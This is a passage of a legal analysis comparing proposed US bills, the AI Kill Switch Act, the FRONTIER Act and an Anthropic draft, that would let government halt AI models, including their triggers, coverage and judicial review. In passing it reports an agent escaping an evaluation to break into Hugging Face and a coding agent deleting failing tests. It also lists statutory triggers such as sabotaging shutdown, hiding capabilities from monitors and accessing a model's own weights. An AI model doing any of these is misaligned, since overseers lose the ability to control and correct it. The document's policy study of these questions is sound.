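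The rewritten halt clause is much safer on this point, because its definition of imminent danger provides both a policy and a boundary. With the clause and the adjustable threshold together, the Secretary would have two main tasks, keeping the list of covered facilities up to date and determining whether one of them is dangerous. The second is the kind of fact-finding that even Justice Gorsuch accepts. A challenge to the statute would therefore probably focus on the power to change the threshold. If a court struck down that power, the original threshold of 10^20 could remain in force, provided Congress had made the two provisions severable.

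## Checking current proposals against the tests

Two House bills would give a federal agency an express power to halt AI models, and a draft bill from Anthropic would give that power to a federal court. None had become law by December 5, 2026.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on July 23. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January.

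Representative Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on the same day, with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Representative Trahan, a cosponsor, published an outline of changes to the FRONTIER Act on November 19, but Broadband Breakfast found no new bill text a week later. Both bills lapse if this Congress ends without passing them. Anthropic's draft has no sponsor or bill number.

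### Who the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, order a company to shut down an AI system. The system must have taken more than $100 million of computing to develop, at American cloud prices. At $3 per accelerator-hour, that sum buys

$100 million ÷ $3 = 33 million accelerator-hours,

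which the example site's 100,000 chips would use up in about 14 days. At 40 percent of their theoretical speed, they would perform about 4.8 × 10^25 operations in that time, roughly half the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

The company must also operate the system, offer it to others, and have earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. The phrase "from such technology" could defeat an order against a new model. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so it earned nothing from that model in 2025. If "such technology" means the particular system, the Act could not have applied to Fable 5 before 2027. The government would argue that the phrase covers a developer's whole line of models, which makes more sense as policy. But the Act elsewhere uses "such technology" for one system with its own weights, so the company probably has the better textual argument.

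Models that a company has not released fall outside the Act too, because nobody else can use them. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to that breach and to the problems with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. However, the OpenAI model was unreleased, and the Act also excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The government could argue that the test ended when the agent escaped, since the Act defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, but the Act still would not cover an unreleased model. The bill text is dated July 13, more than a week before OpenAI's disclosure, which may explain why it fits the breach poorly.

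The example order would fail for the same reasons, because the company is still training the model and has no customers for it. The Act's list of actions that the Secretary may order also does not mention training, though it includes stopping inference, ending users' access and shutting the technology down.

An order binds only "the covered entity at issue". A data center owner that only rents out space, power and chips does not operate the model or offer it to anyone, so the Secretary could not order that owner to do anything. But a cloud company that sells access to another developer's model could itself be a covered entity if it earned $500 million from the model.

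The smallest change that would close the coverage gap is to replace "such technology" with "any covered technology" in the parts of the definition about offering a system and earning revenue from it. The Act would then cover a developer's new and unreleased models on the basis of its established products. To cover training too, the drafter should add "or stop its training" to the power to shut a system down.

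The Secretary might be able to make part of this repair without Congress. The Act requires the Secretary to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" by rule within 90 days and then every year. A court would probably uphold a rule that counted revenue from all of a developer's models. It would be more skeptical of a rule that dropped the revenue requirement, because the Act sets no outer limit on these updates and lets the Secretary consider any factor "the Secretary determines relevant".

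### Whether harm must come first

Accounts of the bill differ on what has to happen before a shutdown. *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes a power over models that put human life or the economy at risk. Lieu's office describes a power over any system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The operative text is narrower. The Secretary must determine "that a covered incident has occurred", so a prediction that one will occur is not enough.

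Still, nobody has to have been hurt. The Act recognizes four kinds of covered incident, and only the first involves actual harm:

- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the model down.
- The model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
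- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the Act calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The phrase "credible risk of a covered incident" appears in the Act's provision on the shutdown tools that companies must maintain. A Secretary who wanted to act on a credible risk might cite that provision, but a court would probably reply that Congress used different words when it granted the power to issue orders.

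The last kind of incident is extremely broad. If a user asks a coding agent to repair a program and the agent deletes the tests that the program keeps failing, the agent has arguably pursued an unintended goal. Such incidents are common, so the Act, read literally, would let the Secretary begin the process against almost any widely used model. A judge who asked what else the Secretary could do under the same words, as the Supreme Court did in the eviction case, would find many troubling answers.

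Two parts of the text reduce this danger. The Secretary's action must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so deleted tests would hardly justify a shutdown. The Act's examples of lost control are also much more serious, such as disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or gaining unauthorized access to the model's own weights, and a court could read the general phrase in light of them. In any case, the Act expressly grants the power to shut down a model, so the major questions doctrine should not defeat a proportionate order after a serious incident.

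The procedure is quick. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but does not need their agreement. A company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the request fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The company may also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The Act does not change the standard of review, so the APA and *Loper Bright* would apply, and the court could postpone the order. But the order has no expiry date, and the Act does not require the Secretary to lift it once the danger is over.

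A company that defies an order could face a penalty of $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. That is more than the $7.2 million a day the example site's chips could earn in rent, but only about 11 percent of Anthropic's daily revenue. A company might therefore not withdraw its main product because of the penalty alone. The Secretary can also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order.

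### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act expressly lets the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders "suspending or restricting" the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. The Secretary must first find an "imminent catastrophic risk". An agency would therefore not have to infer a halt power from the provisions on reports, audits and outside assessments that make up most of the Act. Unlike the power in the Kill Switch Act, this one covers models that a company uses only internally, and it applies regardless of the developer's revenue.

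The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model helping to create certain weapons, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Under this definition, the risk has to exist now, but the harm may be months away.

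That makes the trigger much wider than the Mine Act's. Section 8 would probably cover a model still in training if the Secretary had evidence that it would soon help criminals build a biological weapon, but the rewritten clause for the example statute would not. The company would argue that "imminent" must add something to "foreseeable and material". A court might be sympathetic to that argument, but a statute's own definition usually prevails over a word's ordinary meaning.

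The Act excludes risks from information that is publicly available in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". Anthropic's evidence in June that other models could reproduce the Fable 5 exploit would not satisfy this exclusion, because those models were also foundation models. The evidence could still help Anthropic argue that Fable 5 did not materially contribute to the danger.

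The Act also leaves some doubt about whether the Secretary could halt a training run in its early stages. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, which would take the example site about 29 days. If the Secretary intervened in the first week, the company could argue that no frontier model existed yet. The government would reply that the Act's definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model. The government's reading is better, because a power over "development" would achieve little if it began only when training had nearly finished. Congress could remove the doubt by writing "was trained, or is being trained".

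Section 8 also goes further than the Kill Switch Act in covering data center operators other than the developer. An order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knows about the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them, so an operator that knowingly kept running a suspended training job would break the law. The Secretary could not close the operator's whole site, because the power applies only to the model. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs.

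The main gap is the compute threshold. Most Claude models released in 2026 fall below it, according to Kaplan, and the Commerce Department can raise it but not lower it. Changing "increase" to "increase or decrease" in section 3(f) would close this gap, although an update would still need a rulemaking and at least another 180 days to take effect. The drafters should also correct the cross-references in section 3(f), which cite lettered subsections of section 2 for the thresholds, when section 2 has only numbered paragraphs. A court would probably recognize the mistake, but a company fighting a halt would raise it.

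The sponsors should keep Section 8 when they revise the bill. Without it, an official might try to derive a halt power from the rule that a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, but that argument would probably fail. The statement mostly lists owners, addresses and contacts. The penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day, and the Act does not let the department reject a filing because a model is dangerous. The company could also tell the court that Congress had considered an express halt power and removed it.

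### Up to 45 days without a court

The Secretary can begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination of risk. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer a chance to fix the problem and be heard, unless the danger is too imminent. The order lasts up to 45 days. If the developer applies for a hearing within 10 days, the department has 30 days to hold one and decide, and the provisional order lapses a week after that decision. The Secretary may replace it with a 90-day final order and may renew that order any number of times on a new finding.

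No court may review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. If the Secretary never does, courts may never review the provisional one. An order as short as the 18-day June order could easily begin and end before a final order is issued. *Loper Bright* does little to help a company if no judge can decide whether the order fits the statute.

The Act preserves claims that section 8, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. It is less clear whether a company could challenge a particular order on constitutional grounds, for instance by claiming that the Secretary issued it to punish the company for criticizing the government. Courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims, but the phrase "no court shall have jurisdiction" is unusually firm. The Mine Act also denies temporary relief from an imminent-danger order, so there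 is precedent for some delay in judicial review. However, that order depends on what an inspector found in the mine, while a provisional order may depend on a contested forecast.

The federal district court in Washington, D.C., reviews final orders and may suspend one only if it determines that the order is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. This seems stricter than the usual test for interim relief, under which the offshore wind companies had to show only that they were *likely* to win. Disobeying an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and willful violations carry up to 10 years in prison. A company could not disobey a final order and then contest its validity in an enforcement action, because the Act bars such challenges.

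In return, the Act would give companies protections they lacked in June. Federal officials, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under section 8 or another law that expressly mentioned it. A developer could sue over an unauthorized restriction in the same district court, even if the government had acted under a statute that excludes the APA.

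An official could try to avoid this clause by giving another reason for acting, such as keeping technology from foreign spies. But the clause applies if catastrophic risk is a "substantial part" of the ground for acting, so a developer would not have to prove that the other reason was invented. The clause protects only frontier models as the Act defines them, so a company whose model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train could still face orders under the older laws.

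### Asking a judge first

Politico obtained Anthropic's draft and reported on it on October 16, and the company confirmed it was genuine, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The 37-page draft is unfinished, with an empty findings section and several penalties and time limits left blank or in brackets, according to Rijo's *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (2026).

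The draft covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Independent evaluators would examine them every 180 days and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The court could then suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

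This arrangement avoids most of the problems that agencies have had since *Loper Bright*. The department would sue and ask a judge to use a power that Congress had expressly given to the court, so it would have no agency order to defend. Challengers would also have little basis for invoking the major questions doctrine or claiming that Congress had handed its legislative power to the Secretary.

In exchange, the government would mainly lose deference on *facts*. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that under the draft, the court decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. That changes little on legal questions. But courts are usually lenient toward an agency's technical findings, and under the draft the judge would have to be personally convinced that a model could, for example, help someone make a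 pathogen. Justice Kagan's worry that judges are poorly placed to settle technical questions about AI applies fully here.

The draft also requires the court to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that it does not mention the harm of leaving the model available. The company's lawyers could quote this one-sided wording, although a judge who had just found an imminent risk of mass death would almost certainly consider that harm anyway. Hashim thinks the draft arguably makes it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, and criticizes it for not letting the department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe.

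The arrangement would be slower than an agency order, though how much slower is uncertain. The fastest of the six offshore wind rulings took 21 days. At 40 percent of its theoretical speed, the example site could perform

4 × 10^19 × 1.8 million seconds = 7.3 × 10^25 operations

in that time, about seven times the draft's threshold. The comparison is a little unfair, since judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours when the government shows an emergency. But the department would first have to gather enough evidence to convince a judge, and the evaluators might be its main source of information about the company.

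Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company wants courts to act quickly, much as they can for urgent workplace or chemical dangers. He said the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, but agreed that the standard of proof cannot be so high that nobody ever uses it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this reply and rejects the comparison because mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. Mowshowitz thinks the model should come down before the argument begins, and adds that even workplace safety law lets a court issue a temporary order without notice to the employer.

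Mowshowitz is right about the order of events for the gravest dangers. One added sentence would allow for them and leave the final decision with the court:

> The Secretary may suspend the model for up to 14 days while the court considers the petition.

The company would lose two weeks at most if the government was wrong, and the judge would have time to hear both sides. Cimino has promised to revise the draft's language on overriding state laws, but has offered only further discussion of how to block a model.

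### The proposals compared

The marks below show how well each proposal would support a halt order in court. A strong mark for judicial review means a company can get a timely, independent decision.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express halt power | Partial: names a shutdown but not a training halt | Strong: development, deployment and internal use | Partial: only a court may use it |
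| Covered object | Weak: new and unreleased models probably escape | Partial: any model above 10^26 operations, wherever it runs | Strong: models above 10^25 operations |
| Trigger | Partial: an incident must have occurred, but "loss of control" is very broad | Strong: defined risk and size of harm, though "imminent" is loose | Strong: defined harm from three named sources |
| Limits | Weak: proportionate action, but no end date | Strong: 45 days, then renewable orders of 90 days | Strong: an initial 45 days |
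| Room to update | Partial: yearly rules with hardly any boundary | Weak: thresholds can only rise | Weak: the department cannot set safety standards |
| Judicial review | Strong: D.C. Circuit, available at once | Weak at first: none until a final order | Strong: a judge decides before any halt |

The FRONTIER Act is the best starting point for a law that can stop a training run, because it is the only one of the three that clearly gives an agency power over development. The Kill Switch Act is better suited to a product that has gone wrong after release.

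### Arguments for and against any halt power

Lieu mainly argues that the government lacks a proper legal tool. His office notes that in June the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to stop two models. A future administration facing a similar danger would probably act again, whether or not Congress had passed a suitable law. A statute would at least require it to identify a danger and give the company a way to respond. Mowshowitz wants a faster power than Anthropic does, and also prefers a formal mechanism to the June order, arguing that the order permanently damaged relations with allies and trust in American technology.

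The sponsors also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. This is weaker evidence of support for a government shutdown power than it seems, because a company can have the means to switch off its own model even if the government has no power to order it, and voters may feel differently about the two.

Critics fear that officials would misuse the power. Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, warns that the Kill Switch Act would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". This is an exaggeration, because the Act requires an incident and a proportionate response, but its broad definition of lost control gives the warning some basis. After an incident, the Secretary could also order a company to suspend an account that the Secretary considers likely to violate the law or the company's terms of service. An official could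 misuse this power against a political opponent and attract much less publicity than a shutdown would.

Anthropic has grounds for this fear, because a judge found that the Pentagon had tried to make an example of the company. Hashim attributes the weakness of Anthropic's draft partly to that experience. Under the FRONTIER Act, a hostile Secretary could use a provisional order to interrupt a company's product for 45 days without defending the decision in court. The sponsors included safeguards, such as a report to Congress within three days and a ban on repeating a provisional order without materially different facts. A better protection would be to let the district court hear claims that a provisional order exceeds section 8 or violates the Constitution, while the order stays in force.

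A *threat* of a halt is harder to control, because a company may give in before any official signs an order. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause might help, since it covers "any action" with the purpose or effect of limiting a model, but a court would have to decide whether a private phone call counts as an action.

Another objection is that mandatory shutdown systems could make AI less secure, because an attacker who gained control of one could cut off a model that hospitals or power companies depended on. Lieu and Moran's bill partly answers this by leaving direct control of the switch with the company instead of the government. It also directs the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems. But it does not expressly require companies to protect the switch itself against intruders, and its standards for shutting systems down are voluntary.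 Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that reliable shutdown systems will help companies sell AI for more demanding uses, but this depends on those systems being secure.

A halt can also take AI tools away from defenders, as the June order did when it cut off the partners using Mythos 5 for cybersecurity. The FRONTIER Act handles this better than an all-or-nothing power to halt would, because the Secretary may suspend a model for some users or purposes and leave it available for others.

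Finally, a halt power may discourage companies from looking for problems in their models. Under the Kill Switch Act, a developer must report a covered incident within 15 days, and its own report could become the Secretary's evidence for a shutdown. The exemption for structured testing protects a company that finds a problem in the laboratory, but not one that discovers concealed behavior by closely monitoring its released models. Congress may therefore need to treat prompt reporting as a reason for a milder order, because under the current bill voluntary disclosure counts only when the Secretary sets a fine.
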